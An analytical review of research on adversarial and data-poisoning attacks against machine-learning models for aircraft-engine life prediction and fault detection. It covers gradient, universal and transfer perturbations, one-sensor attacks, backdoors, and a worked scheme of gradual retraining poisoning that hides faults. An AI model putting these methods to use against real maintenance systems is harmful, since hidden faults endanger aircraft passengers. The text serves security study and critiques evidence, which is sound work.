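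The attack began at cycle 130, roughly when an average engine in FD001 starts to deteriorate. The continuous version lasted until the engine's data ended, and the temporary version lasted 20 cycles. For each, the researchers tried a constant offset of 0.02% and a random one between 0.01% and 0.05%. They tested 37 engines that had enough data. The table gives the root-mean-square error (RMSE) in cycles. The LSTM's errors under attack come from Mode (2020), *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Enabled Industry 4.0 Prognostics*, a master's thesis that covers the same experiment.

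| Model | No attack | 20 cycles, constant | 20 cycles, random | Continuous, constant | Continuous, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 7.50 | 31.46 | 46.91 | 85.07 | 139.15 |
| LSTM | 6.09 | 20.04 | 21.80 | 38.07 | 49.13 |
| GRU | 5.36 | 17.64 | 19.30 | 35.38 | 43.80 |

The random offsets did more damage than the constant ones. This need not contradict the toy model, because every random offset in the stated range is positive, so they did not cancel out. If they were spread evenly across that range, their average was 0.03%, larger than the constant offset of 0.02%.

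On engine 17, the continuous attack made the LSTM and GRU estimates jump to around 200 cycles while the true remaining life was falling below 100. An engineer might reasonably have concluded that the engine needed no attention. The CNN's estimate jumped above its value at the start of the engine's life, and Mode and colleagues thought this would be more likely to make someone suspect a fault.

After the temporary attack's 20 cycles of false data, the predictions took more than 45 cycles to recover. With a window of 80 cycles, each false reading stays in the model's input for 80 predictions, so the predictions could remain wrong for weeks after an attacker removes their device from the aircraft.

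Among four GRU models, the one with an 80-cycle window was the most accurate without an attack, with an error of 5.36. The one with a 70-cycle window was a little less accurate, with an error of 6.89, but the attack affected it least. Mode and colleagues suggest choosing a model for both accuracy and resistance to attack, although one comparison of four networks is weak evidence for any particular window length.

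The size of these errors is hard to explain. In NASA's file, the temperature at the low-pressure compressor outlet varies between 641.82 and 642.37 degrees Rankine over the first five cycles of the first training engine. An offset of 0.02% is about 0.13 degrees, less than a quarter of that variation. The unaltered data contain many larger fluctuations, yet the CNN's error on them was only 7.50 cycles. A persistent offset does add up while noise cancels out, but an error of 139 cycles is far larger than one would expect from the toy model. The CNN result needs to be repeated independently, which should be possible because the team published its code.

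### Calculating the change from the model

Mode and Hoque (2020), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)*, then used gradients to choose the direction of each change. They borrowed two methods from research on image recognition, where small changes to the pixels of a picture can make a model misidentify it. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step:

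M′ = M + ε · sign(∇J(M, y))

M is the original window and M′ the altered one. J is the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, and y is the correct remaining life. The gradient ∇J is how the loss changes with each reading, and "sign" keeps only whether that change is positive or negative. Every reading therefore moves by the full ε in the direction that increases the error, as in the toy model.

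The basic iterative method takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient before each one:

M′ₖ₊₁ = clip[M′ₖ + α · sign(∇J(M′ₖ, y))]

The step size is α, and "clip" pulls back any reading that has moved further than ε from its original value. Mode and Hoque set ε to 0.3 and took 100 steps of 0.003. A reading reaches the limit only if it moves in the same direction at all 100 steps, so the altered window usually ends up closer to the original than in the one-step attack.

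Recalculating the direction matters because one that raises the error at the start may lower it further along. In tests on the GRU with a limit of 1.2, the one-step attack gave an error of 32.63 cycles and the iterative attack 53.67. Mode's thesis reports that with a limit of 1.3, the one-step error barely changed, at 32.78, but the iterative error rose to 61.34.

These attacks increase the error without aiming for a missed alert or a false one. If the loss is the squared error (ŷ − y)², its gradient is

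∇J = 2(ŷ − y) · ∇ŷ

The sign of ŷ − y sets the direction of the attack, so the attacker can't choose it. The attack raises the estimate if the model already overestimates an engine's remaining life and lowers it if the model underestimates. The formula also requires the correct remaining life, which nobody knows while the engine is flying. An attacker could avoid both problems by using the gradient of the prediction itself and choosing whether to push the prediction up or down.

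Mode and Hoque tested 37 engines with at least 150 cycles of data. They reported that at ε = 0.3 the one-step attack increased RMSE by 194 to 234%, depending on the model, and the iterative attack by 394 to 451%. In the thesis, Mode gives increases of 94 to 134% and 294 to 351% for the same three models. Each figure is exactly 100 percentage points lower, so the paper probably gives the attacked error as a percentage of the original error and mistakenly calls it an increase. By the thesis's figures, the LSTM's error rose from 5.83 cycles to about 13.6 in the one-step attack and about 26.3 in the iterative one.

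*Predictive Maintenance* (2026) reports an RMSE of 13.28 for a recent LSTM on FD001 with no attacker. Mode and Hoque's LSTM had about the same error under the one-step attack and about twice that error under the iterative attack. The comparison is rough because Mode and Hoque tested engines with long histories, which are easier to predict.

The CNN's prediction for engine 4 was 132 cycles without an attack. It fell to 97 under the one-step attack and 78 under the iterative one, drops of 27% and 41%. Both are large errors, but an airline that schedules removal when 30 cycles remain would do nothing differently. Mode and Hoque also describe an engine whose estimate rose, but their percentages for it don't match the cycle counts.

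For engine 17, the GRU's predicted remaining life stayed almost constant until cycle 104 under the one-step attack and until cycle 129 under the iterative attack, then began to fall. This might deceive an engineer more easily than a sudden jump would, because the prediction for a healthy engine is normally flat early in its life.

### One perturbation for many engines

The gradient attacks require a new calculation for every window, and the attacker has to see the genuine readings before altering them. In *Universal Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based Prognostics*, Basak, Rathore and colleagues (2021) looked for a single set of changes that would work on almost any window. An attacker could calculate these changes in advance and add them to whatever readings came in. For a window of 80 cycles and 14 sensors, the set is a list of 1,120 small numbers.

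The method starts with a list of zeros. It adds the current list to each example window in turn and checks whether the prediction is more than 10% above the true remaining life. If not, it finds the smallest extra change, in the direction of the gradient, that would push the prediction past that mark, and adds this change to the list. It then trims any number in the list that exceeds ε. After each pass, it shuffles the windows and goes through them again. It stops when the predictions for 99% of the windows are past the 10% mark, or after three passes.

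Basak and colleagues tried limits of different orders of magnitude on the changes to the readings and chose 0.01, with all readings scaled from 0 to 1. Smaller changes had little effect, and larger ones were visible on a chart. They aimed only to raise the predictions, because they considered an unexpected engine failure much worse than unnecessary maintenance. The table gives the share of predictions that were more than 10% too high.

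| Model making the prediction | No attack | Perturbation calculated on the LSTM | Perturbation calculated on the GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 28.41% | 86.86% | 85.05% |
| GRU | 20.87% | 81.27% | 81.50% |

When each model received the perturbation calculated using that model, the average percentage error rose from 14.66% to 48.33% for the LSTM and from 13.63% to 43.88% for the GRU.

The 10% mark allows a smaller error, in cycles, near the end of an engine's life than early on. A prediction of 23 cycles counts as a success for the attacker if the true value is 20, but a prediction of 130 does not if the true value is 120. Basak and colleagues chose a relative measure because a small overestimate matters more when an engine is about to fail. But more than a quarter of the LSTM's predictions exceeded the mark even without an attack, and the count does not show how many engines would have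 missed a maintenance deadline. The rise in average error is better evidence that the attack did more than push predictions already close to the mark past it.

Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *ConfGuard*, fitted a reusable perturbation to their own model that moved FD001 predictions by 65.3 cycles on average, mostly towards false alerts. They also calculated separate changes for individual windows, which could lower the prediction by a median of 67.0 cycles but raise it by only 8.8. They had trained the model to predict at most 125 remaining cycles, which probably left little room to raise the estimates for healthy engines. This result weakens the assumption that an attacker can cause missed alerts as easily as false ones, at least on models with such a cap.

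### Attacks on a model the attacker has never seen

An attacker needs the internal parameters of a company's model to calculate a gradient attack or a reusable perturbation directly on it. Researchers avoid this requirement by calculating the changes on a substitute model and applying them to the target model. If the target model also makes wrong predictions, the attack has transferred.

Mode and Hoque tried this with every pairing of their three networks. The table gives the RMSE under the iterative attack.

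| Model used to calculate the attack | Error of the CNN | Error of the LSTM | Error of the GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | – | 28.45 | 24.12 |
| LSTM | 31.13 | – | 18.65 |
| GRU | 30.45 | 19.52 | – |
| No attack | 7.92 | 5.83 | 5.77 |

Even the weakest transferred attack more than tripled the GRU's error. The LSTM and GRU had larger errors under attacks calculated on the CNN than under attacks calculated on each other. One-step attacks transferred less well, producing errors between 10.89 and 18.23 cycles. Mode's thesis adds two more kinds of network, and all 20 pairings of the five show the same pattern, with iterative attacks producing errors from 17.66 to 32.64 cycles.

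Attacks transfer between models because models trained on the same engines tend to respond to the readings in similar ways. Suppose a second toy model has weights of the same size as the first, and 80% of them have the same sign. If the attack calculated on the first model is used on the second, 80% of the changes move the prediction in the direction the attacker wants and 20% move it the opposite way. The attack still shifts the prediction by 13.4 cycles, 60% of the 22.4-cycle shift in the first model.

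The attack calculated on the CNN gave the LSTM an error of 28.45, while the thesis's percentages imply only about 26.3 for the attack calculated on the LSTM itself. This is unexpected, because an attack normally does the most damage to the model whose gradients were used to calculate it. The iterative method may have stopped short of the worst case, or the percentages may still contain a mistake.

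Basak and colleagues found that a perturbation made for one model worked almost as well on another. The LSTM overestimated remaining life by more than 10% in 86.86% of predictions with a perturbation made for it, and in 85.05% with one made for the GRU. They argue that an attacker without access to a company's model could therefore train a substitute and use it to create the perturbation.

But in these experiments the substitute and target models learned from the same 100 engines. To train a substitute, an outsider would need run-to-failure records from similar engines, which manufacturers rarely publish. Someone who steals those records from a cloud platform may be able to steal the target model too. A substitute would help an intruder most if they obtained old data but not the current model, or if the company retrained the model after the theft.

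### How much would the attacker have to control?

Mode and colleagues altered three sensors. The gradient attacks and the reusable perturbation altered 14 of the 21 sensors in FD001, leaving out the seven whose constant readings carry no information. They therefore changed 1,120 readings in each 80-cycle window for an LSTM or GRU, and 1,400 in each 100-cycle window for the CNN.

The researchers answered some of the practical objections, but each in a different set-up. The 2019 experiment used few sensors, the reusable perturbation needed no live calculation, and the transfer tests did not require knowledge of the model. None of the three papers reports a gradient attack calculated for only three sensors and then transferred to an unseen model. Judging by the toy model, an attacker limited to three of the 14 sensors would lose nearly 80% of the effect, but the true loss depends on which sensors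 a model relies on.

Overlapping windows also make the reusable perturbation harder to apply. After each flight, the newest readings enter the window and the oldest drop out, so a reading from flight 200 is the latest of 80 when it arrives, the second-latest after flight 201, and so on. The perturbation has a separate number for each position, so the attacker might have to raise that reading for one prediction and lower it for the next. Someone who can rewrite the window just before it reaches the model could do this, but a device on the aircraft couldn't, because it sends each reading only once.

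This weakens Basak and colleagues' claim that an attacker could easily use the perturbation in real time. The perturbation would work for an intruder in the ground software, but that intruder might well have the computing power to calculate a new one each time. An attacker on an aircraft would need a perturbation that stays the same as the window moves, such as a constant offset for each sensor. Mode and colleagues tested constant offsets but did not calculate them from a model.

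Both papers by Mode and his co-authors describe an attacker who attaches a device to the aircraft's Controller Area Network bus. The researchers based this on the 2019 US government alert, which concerned light aircraft, whereas C-MAPSS simulates the engine of a large airliner. They argued that someone with that much access might target maintenance data instead of the flight systems because a direct attack is more likely to be detected, while a wrong estimate of remaining life does its harm later. That is a fair reason for an attacker who is willing to wait, but the delay also gives mechanics more time to find the worn part by other means.

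### Would the false readings look normal?

In image research, a change counts as small if a person can't see it. Basak and colleagues used a similar test by comparing charts of the original and altered readings. But airlines can have software check the data, so it is more useful to compare the size of the change with the sensor's ordinary noise.

Across the FD001 training engines, the temperature at the low-pressure compressor outlet ranges from 641.21 to 644.53 degrees Rankine, a span of about 3.3 degrees. A limit of 0.01 of that span allows a change of 0.03 degrees, or 0.02 °C. The first engine's reading rises by ten times as much, 0.33 degrees, between its first two cycles, and an ordinary industrial thermocouple is accurate only to within a degree or two Celsius. No check on single readings could therefore pick out a change that small.

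An attacker also needs access to data recorded precisely enough to hold such a small change. NASA's file records this temperature to two decimal places, so it can hold a change of 0.03 degrees. If an airline's database stored temperatures in whole degrees, the smallest possible edit would be one degree, about 30 times too large.

Whether the 0.3 limit in Mode and Hoque's experiment is small is harder to judge, because they don't state the scale of their readings. Basak and colleagues used the same team's trained models with readings scaled from 0 to 1, which suggests that Mode and Hoque used that scale too. If so, the attacker could move a reading by 30% of its range, or one degree for this temperature. In the one-step attack, one reading might be a degree too high and the next a degree too low, and that swing would stand out from the usual noise. If Mode and Hoque measured the readings in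 standard deviations, another common choice, the change would be only about 0.15 degrees and noise would hide it.

Mode and Hoque argue that such changes are hard to detect because the altered readings often stay within the sensor's normal limits. A simple range check would miss those readings, but a check for sudden jumps between cycles or a comparison between sensors might still catch them.

Readings from one engine are related because they all depend on the same flow of air and fuel. C-MAPSS includes both the physical speed of the fan and its corrected speed, which is adjusted for the temperature of the incoming air. In FD001 that temperature is constant, so the two speeds should rise and fall together apart from noise. A gradient attack treats them as unrelated inputs and may raise one while lowering the other. If changes are limited to 0.01, noise would hide the mismatch in any single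 flight, but if it persisted in one direction, it might show up in an average over many flights.

The formulas in the three turbofan papers from 2019 to 2021 limit each altered reading separately and do not require the readings to agree with each other. An attacker could add that requirement by changing related sensors together, but this would rule out some of the most effective changes. The experiments do not show how much of a 22-cycle or 65-cycle shift would remain.

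### What simulated engines leave open

The evidence is less varied than it may seem from the number of papers. Mode and Hoque worked on both early studies, and Basak and colleagues attacked models that the same team had trained. All three studies used FD001. Arunkumar and colleagues trained their own model. Their reusable attack was much weaker on the more varied FD004, raising the RMSE only from 14.9 to 19.5 cycles.

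FD001 suits an attacker because only wear and noise change its temperature readings, so a model can learn to give great weight to a fraction of a degree. *Hybrid quantum recurrent neural network for remaining useful life prediction* (2025) describes FD001 as the most controlled of the four subsets. On an airliner, a hot afternoon or a heavy take-off changes the temperature by many degrees, so a model trained on such flights has to give small differences less weight, or correct for the weather and the load before using them.

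The same variation could also help an attacker. When genuine readings scatter widely, a false reading can be further from the true value without seeming unusual, so the attacker might be able to use a larger ε. Recorded airline data would show which effect is stronger, but none was available for the published turbofan attacks.

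## Can a fault detector be made to miss a fault or report one that is not there?

Researchers have made fault detectors miss real faults and report false ones in experiments, mostly on laboratory bearings and a simulated chemical plant. An attack that slightly shifts a prediction of remaining life causes a small error, but a fault classifier or anomaly detector changes its answer only if the attack moves a case across the boundary between two answers, such as healthy and faulty.

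### A boundary between two sensors

Suppose a classifier reads exhaust temperature and fan vibration, both scaled so that 0 is typical of a new engine and 1 is the worst on record. It adds the two readings and reports a fault if the total is 1 or more. The last two columns give the smallest change that would reverse the result.

| Engine | Temperature | Vibration | Total | Answer | Change to both readings | Change to one reading |
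|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, nearly new | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | Healthy | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| B, worn but sound | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.98 | Healthy | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| C, early fault | 0.54 | 0.50 | 1.04 | Faulty | Just over 0.02 | Just over 0.04 |
| D, advanced fault | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.70 | Faulty | Just over 0.35 | Just over 0.70 |

An attacker who can change each reading by at most 0.03 could cause a false alert on engine B and a missed alert on engine C, but couldn't change the detector's result for A or D. An attack's success rate therefore depends on how many engines are near the boundary as well as on the method.

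For a classifier that multiplies each reading by a weight w and compares the total s with a threshold t, an attacker who changes every reading by the same amount needs at least

|s − t| / (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Adding more readings of similar weight reduces the change needed to each, as in the toy life predictor with 1,120 inputs.

A fault becomes harder to hide as the engine wears. If engine C's total rises by 0.01 per flight, an attacker with a limit of 0.03 can hide the fault on this flight and the next. On the flight after that, the true total is 1.06, and the largest allowed change lowers it only to 1.00, which the classifier reports as a fault.

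### Motor bearings in a laboratory

In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Condition-Based Maintenance Capabilities*, Habibollahi Najaf Abadi (2021) attacked classifiers that diagnose bearing faults from vibration. The recordings, from Case Western Reserve University, are of a two-horsepower electric motor whose bearings had artificial damage to the inner ring, the outer ring or a ball. Habibollahi Najaf Abadi condensed each tenth of a second of vibration into 12 features, such as its peak and average strength.

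The hypothetical attacker knew which features the classifier used and had similar training data, but didn't know what type of model it was. The attacker calculated a one-step gradient attack on a substitute neural network, then transferred it to seven other classifiers. The attack changed each feature by between 0.01 and 0.05. The paper's example includes a negative value for average vibration strength, which is impossible in raw units, so the features had been rescaled. If the scale is in standard deviations, as seems likely, the largest change was only a twentieth of the usual variation.

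Results varied widely between classifiers. The F1 score combines the share of a classifier's reports that are correct with the share of real cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. At a change of 0.05, the F1 score of quadratic discriminant analysis, a statistical classifier, fell from 0.96 to 0.52. The score of a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, fell from 1 to 0.83. The score of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares each case with the most similar ones in its training data, stayed at 0.99.

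For three classifiers, the paper gives enough detail to separate the errors at a change of 0.03:

| Classifier | Healthy bearings reported as faulty | Faulty bearings reported as healthy | Faulty bearings given the wrong fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 498 of 658 (76%) | 3 of 3,693 (0.1%) | 204 (5.5%) |
| Small neural network | 0 of 658 | 4 of 3,693 (0.1%) | 55 (1.5%) |
| Single decision tree | 0 of 672 | 1 of 3,679 (less than 0.1%) | 239 (6.5%) |

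Mistaking one fault for another would often do little harm, because a mechanic who looks for outer-ring damage and finds inner-ring damage will still replace the bearing. The random forest's false alerts would be expensive, but the other two classifiers produced none, so the problem was specific to that model.

The attack caused few missed alerts because it pushed each case away from the correct answer but not toward any particular wrong one, and for most damaged bearings the nearest wrong answer was evidently another fault. An attacker who wanted missed alerts would push cases toward "normal", so the low number doesn't show that faults are hard to hide. In Habibollahi Najaf Abadi's plots, the misclassified cases lay where the conditions overlapped, while the well-separated groups kept their correct labels, as expected from the two-sensor example.

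The attack also altered the 12 features rather than the vibration itself. Three of these features are the peak, the average strength, and the crest factor, which is the peak divided by the average strength. Changing them separately can produce a combination that no real vibration could have. An intruder in the software that passes features to the model could insert such a combination, but someone tampering with the sensor could not.

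### A simulated chemical plant

*On Adversarial Vulnerability of PHM algorithms* (Yan, Yang and Qiu, 2021) uses two simulated datasets, though it describes its two targets as real-world applications. PHM stands for prognostics and health management. The three researchers worked at General Electric's research centre. One dataset was C-MAPSS, and the other was the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated chemical plant with 52 measurements and 20 kinds of fault, which researchers use to compare fault detectors.

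The plant's anomaly detector uses a neural network to predict measurements from the previous 120 samples, or six hours of data. It combines the differences between the predicted and actual measurements into one score, allowing for how much each difference normally varies and how the differences vary together. A high score triggers an alert.

Yan and colleagues assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Their iterative gradient attack raised the scores of normal samples to cause false alerts and lowered the scores of faulty ones to cause missed alerts. They measured the effect with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty sample scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect detector has an area of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

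| Largest change to a measurement (normalised units) | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.94 |
| 0.00025 | 0.88 |
| 0.00825 | 0.69 |
| 0.035 | 0.62 |

At the largest change, the detector was only a little better than guessing. But the area under the curve combines attacks that hide faults with attacks that create false alerts, and it covers every possible threshold, so we can't tell the rate of missed or false alerts from it. An attacker trying to hide a fault would alter only the faulty samples, and Yan and colleagues don't report that case separately.

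The smallest change may also be too small for a sensor to record. If the change is measured in standard deviations and the sensor's range covers six of them, a 12-bit converter, a common type, records values in steps of about 0.0015 standard deviations. That is six times the change, so the attacker would have to alter the data after it leaves the converter.

Yan and colleagues attacked a model that predicts remaining engine life, using the FD003 subset of C-MAPSS. Changing its inputs by up to 0.065 standard deviations increased its root-mean-square error from 15.6 to 38.8 cycles. This was the study's only test on aircraft engine data, and it did not include a fault detector.

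*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues, 2024) tested three neural networks on an extended version of the same plant simulation, with 28 faults. The networks identified the plant's condition correctly 89 to 91% of the time, but their accuracy dropped sharply under changes smaller than 0.05 standard deviations. The paper reports only overall accuracy, so it's unclear how many of the errors were missed faults.

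One of the six attacks by Pozdnyakov and colleagues required no knowledge of the model's interior. The attacker recorded the diagnosis system's inputs and outputs, trained a copy of the model on those records, and used the copy to calculate how to change the inputs. This worked about as well as the white-box attacks, which do require knowledge of the interior, and the researchers consider it potentially the most dangerous. An airline employee could collect similar records, but alerts are so rare that the employee would need many records to learn which inputs trigger one.

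An attacker may need to change only one of the 52 measurements. *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense* describes a black-box attack that does this. On the plant data, it succeeded almost as often as the strongest comparable white-box attacks that change every variable, and on a second dataset it succeeded more often. This matters for aircraft because an attacker with access to one sensor often can't access the others.

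### Vibration that imitates a healthy machine

A damaged bearing vibrates at a different mix of frequencies from a healthy one. An ordinary gradient attack doesn't account for this mix, so the altered signal may fool the model used to calculate it but not another. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating practical adversarial robustness of fault diagnosis systems via spectrogram-aware ensemble method*, therefore changed the frequencies as well. On the Case Western data, their attack reduced the accuracy of unseen models by 41 percentage points on average, compared with 22 to 29 points for four older attacks. On the team's own test rig, the reduction ranged from 3 to 88 points, depending on the model used to calculate the attack and the model attacked. An attacker who doesn't know the target model therefore couldn't predict how well the attack would work.

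Mostly the same team then tested whether an attacker could choose which wrong answer the detector gives. *Black-box adversarial examples via frequency distortion against fault diagnosis systems* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack that moves a signal's frequencies away from those typical of its true condition and towards those typical of another. The team limited each change to 5% of the signal's range. The table gives average F1 scores for five networks under attacks calculated on a sixth. A lower score means a more successful attack.

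| Data and attack | Any wrong answer | One chosen wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Case Western, ordinary iterative attack | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Case Western, frequency attack | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Team's rig, ordinary iterative attack | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Team's rig, frequency attack | 0.63 | 0.64 |

On the Case Western data, the ordinary attack almost always failed when it had to produce a particular answer. The frequency attack did better, and Lee and colleagues found that its advantage was especially large when it disguised a fault as a healthy bearing. The scores combine all the conditions, so they don't give a missed-alert rate. The 5% limit also allows larger changes than it seems to, because damaged bearings produce sharp spikes, and 5% of the range between the highest and lowest spike can be a large part of the signal in the quiet stretches between them.

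Bezyrgiannidis, Polymeropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities*, tampered with a working machine instead of its data. They made five changes to a ventilation fan at a Greek fibre factory during scheduled stops, then ran its readings through neural networks already trained to diagnose it. When they shifted the vibration sensor by about 5 millimetres and turned it by 15 degrees, the most accurate network classified the fan as normal in 50.4% of its predictions and falsely reported a cracked support in 35.8%. Causing this false alert required no calculation or knowledge of the model.

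The other four changes affected the fan itself, so they are weaker evidence about false data. With a magnet on the fan wheel, the network correctly classified the wheel as unbalanced 89.3% of the time. It missed a real defect, a badly fitted bearing on a worn shaft, by classifying it as normal 68.7% of the time, but the sensor readings were genuine.

### Are missed alerts harder to cause than false ones?

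Serious faults are probably harder to hide than false ones are to create, but the opposite may be true of early faults. Suppose an anomaly detector measures how far two readings, x and y, are from their expected values in standard deviations, and raises an alert when

√(x² + y²) > 3

An attacker can cause a false alert on a healthy engine at (0, 0) by moving either reading just over 3 in either direction. Hiding a serious fault at (4, 4) requires falsifying both readings, because resetting one to 0 still leaves a distance of 4, above the alert threshold of 3. An early fault at (3.1, 0.5) has a distance of only 3.14, so lowering the first reading by 0.15 hides it. That is one-twentieth of the change needed for the false alert.

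If engineers set a high threshold, ordinary false alerts are rare because most healthy engines fall well below it, but early faults lie close to it and are easier to hide.

An attacker who wants to cause a false alert needs to succeed less often than one who wants to hide a fault. One false reading may be enough to trigger an inspection, unless the system waits for several in a row. To hide a fault, the attacker has to succeed on every flight while the wear increases, and one failed attempt could reveal the fault.

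The experiments don't settle whether false alerts are easier to cause than missed ones. Habibollahi Najaf Abadi's random forest produced far more false alerts than missed ones, but the other two classifiers in that comparison produced no false alerts. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that causing a missed alert requires a better-designed attack, because the attacker has to make the model give one particular answer.

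### How much applies to aircraft?

None of these fault-diagnosis experiments used recordings from an aircraft.

| Study | Source of the data | What the attacker knew |
|---|---|---|
| Habibollahi Najaf Abadi | Laboratory motor bearings | Features and similar data, but not the model |
| Yan and colleagues | Simulated chemical plant and simulated jet engines | Everything about the model |
| Pozdnyakov and colleagues | Simulated chemical plant | Everything, or only inputs and outputs |
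| Kim and colleagues; Lee and colleagues | Laboratory bearings | Training data, but not the target model |
| Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues | Fan in a working factory | Nothing about the model |

Fault detectors for jet engines should also be vulnerable near the boundaries between categories, because any system that sorts cases into categories has this weakness. The attack success rates will probably differ, though. The Case Western motor ran at around 1,750 revolutions per minute with damage made on purpose, and several classifiers scored a perfect 1 before the attack. Jet engine shafts turn several times faster, at speeds that change throughout the flight, and vibration from many other parts reaches the same sensor. Readings from different conditions would overlap more, so more cases would lie near a boundary. But the model would also make more mistakes without an attack, and engineers might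 trust it less.

An attacker's access would also differ. The bearing recordings contain between 10,000 and 48,000 values per second, whereas an aircraft's quick access recorder typically stores one per second. Equipment on the aircraft usually reduces the vibration to a few summary values before sending the data, so an intruder in an airline's database could change those values, much as Habibollahi Najaf Abadi did, but would have no waveform to alter. The frequency attacks would require access to the monitoring equipment on the aircraft.

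Borderline cases are scarce in real maintenance records, so this weakness is hard to measure. *Generating Bearing Vibration Signals at User-Specified Fault Probabilities* (2026) describes how to create artificial signals that a classifier rates at a chosen probability of failure. Engineers could use such signals to test how easily a classifier changes its answer near the boundary, although the method itself is not an attack.

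Research on flight data has mostly looked for unusual flying or false position reports, not failing parts. *Generative Adversarial Evasion and Out-of-Distribution Detection for UAV Cyber-Attacks* (2025) deals with drone telemetry and an intrusion detector. Its attack makes malicious data resemble a harmless anomaly instead of normal operation. In maintenance, this approach could hide a fault even when the detector raises an alert, if the engineer attributes the readings to a broken sensor.

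## What can poisoned training data do to a maintenance model?

Poisoned training data can make a maintenance model less accurate overall, make it miss one particular fault, or plant a hidden rule that makes it miss faults only when a chosen pattern appears. Mitra, Nipu and colleagues planted such a rule in a model that four simulated airlines trained together (*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, 2026). When the pattern appeared, the model reported about 95% of sensor windows from failing engines as healthy, yet its ordinary test results hardly changed. The engine data came from C-MAPSS, a NASA simulator. No published poisoning experiment on a maintenance model appears to have used data recorded on aircraft in service.

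False data can enter a training set in four ways. An attacker may falsify readings that an airline stores and later uses for retraining, or change the labels that record what was wrong with a part. A supplier may deliver corrupted data or a corrupted model. If several airlines train a shared model, one of them may falsify its contribution.

### General damage, targeted errors and backdoors

NIST classifies poisoning attacks by their effect on the finished model. The effect largely determines whether an ordinary accuracy test would reveal the attack.

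| Effect | Example in maintenance | Result of an ordinary accuracy test |
|---|---|---|
| General damage | Random false labels make the model worse on every engine | A clear drop |
| Targeted error | The model misses torn valve seals on one aircraft type and works normally elsewhere | Little change, unless the test data include enough torn seals from that type |
| Backdoor | The model misses a worn compressor only when one temperature reading is unusually low | Little change, because the test data don't contain the pattern |

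In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) compared general damage with backdoors, using one collection of pictures of handwritten digits and another of clothing. They trained three kinds of classifier on 8,000 pictures from each collection after altering 5, 10 or 20% of them. The label-flipping attack gave randomly chosen pictures a random wrong label. The backdoor attack put a small white square in the corner of each chosen picture and gave all of these pictures the same false label. The table shows the percentage of ordinary test pictures that each model classified correctly, and the last column shows the percentage of test pictures with the square that received the attacker's label.

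| Pictures and model | Accuracy, clean training | Accuracy, 20% of labels flipped | Accuracy, 5% backdoored | Backdoor success at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | 90.1 | 83.0 | 90.1 | 98.6 |
| Digits, linear support vector machine | 84.0 | 79.1 | 83.3 | 99.6 |
| Digits, random forest | 94.8 | 94.0 | 94.8 | 100 |
| Clothing, logistic regression | 83.0 | 78.0 | 82.3 | 96.7 |
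| Clothing, linear support vector machine | 76.7 | 70.7 | 76.2 | 99.3 |
| Clothing, random forest | 84.6 | 84.4 | 84.6 | 99.2 |

The random forest was the most accurate model and the least affected by false labels, but the backdoor worked on it almost every time. A model's resistance to random errors therefore doesn't show that it will resist a backdoor.

These rates may not carry over to engines. A white square never occurs naturally in the corner of these pictures, so a model can learn it easily. An unnatural sensor reading might fail a range check, while a more ordinary one could be harder to learn and might sometimes appear by chance. Khan and Abusaqer also flipped labels at random, but an attacker could choose the labels that matter most.

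### False readings that become training data

Engineers retrain models because engines age, routes change and manufacturers redesign parts. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, assumes that a typical AI system may retrain periodically on data from its own operation.

A simple vibration detector is enough to show how stored false readings can affect the next model. Suppose it learns from 1,000 healthy flights with a mean vibration of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. It flags anything above the mean plus three standard deviations:

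1.0 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.30

An attacker adds 50 flights at 1.6, labelled healthy. The mean rises to 1.029 and the standard deviation to 0.161, so the threshold becomes

1.029 + 3 × 0.161 ≈ 1.51

The detector now misses a fault that produces a vibration of 1.45, even though the false flights make up less than 5% of the data. They raise the threshold mainly by increasing the standard deviation, which the threshold formula multiplies by three.

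The attacker may not need to falsify the labels. If a healthy engine has false readings of 1.6, the old detector raises alerts, mechanics find nothing wrong, and someone correctly labels the flights as healthy. Because the engine is healthy, neither a workshop inspection nor waiting to see whether it fails would expose the false readings. To detect them, the airline would need a second measurement of the vibration.

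If engineers instead reject any training flight above the current threshold, 50 flights at 1.29 still pass, but they raise the threshold only to about 1.36. The next 50 can then have slightly higher values and still pass.

| Retraining | Vibration on the 50 added flights | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.29 | 1.36 |
| Second | 1.35 | 1.43 |
| Third | 1.42 | 1.50 |

After three rounds the detector misses the fault at 1.45, although every false flight was below the threshold in force when the attacker added it. This calculation assumes that the airline keeps all the old data and adds no new genuine flights. If each retraining used 1,000 fresh genuine flights and 50 false ones, the threshold would level off at about 1.41 and the detector would still catch the fault. The threshold would have no such limit if the attacker supplied 10% or more of the flights each time. Supplying that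 share from one aircraft is hard when the threshold comes from a whole fleet, but much easier when each engine's threshold is based on its own history.

*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) applies the gradual method to neural networks that look for abnormal readings in industrial plants. The attacker controls one or more sensors and knows the detector's parameters and retraining schedule. Each false reading must raise no alert, because only such readings enter the training set. The retrained detector must also still accept normal data, because a rush of false alerts would reveal the attack. Over several retrainings, the detector comes to accept the reading the attacker wants to send, such as a low water level from a full tank. The method worked on artificial signals and on recorded plant data.

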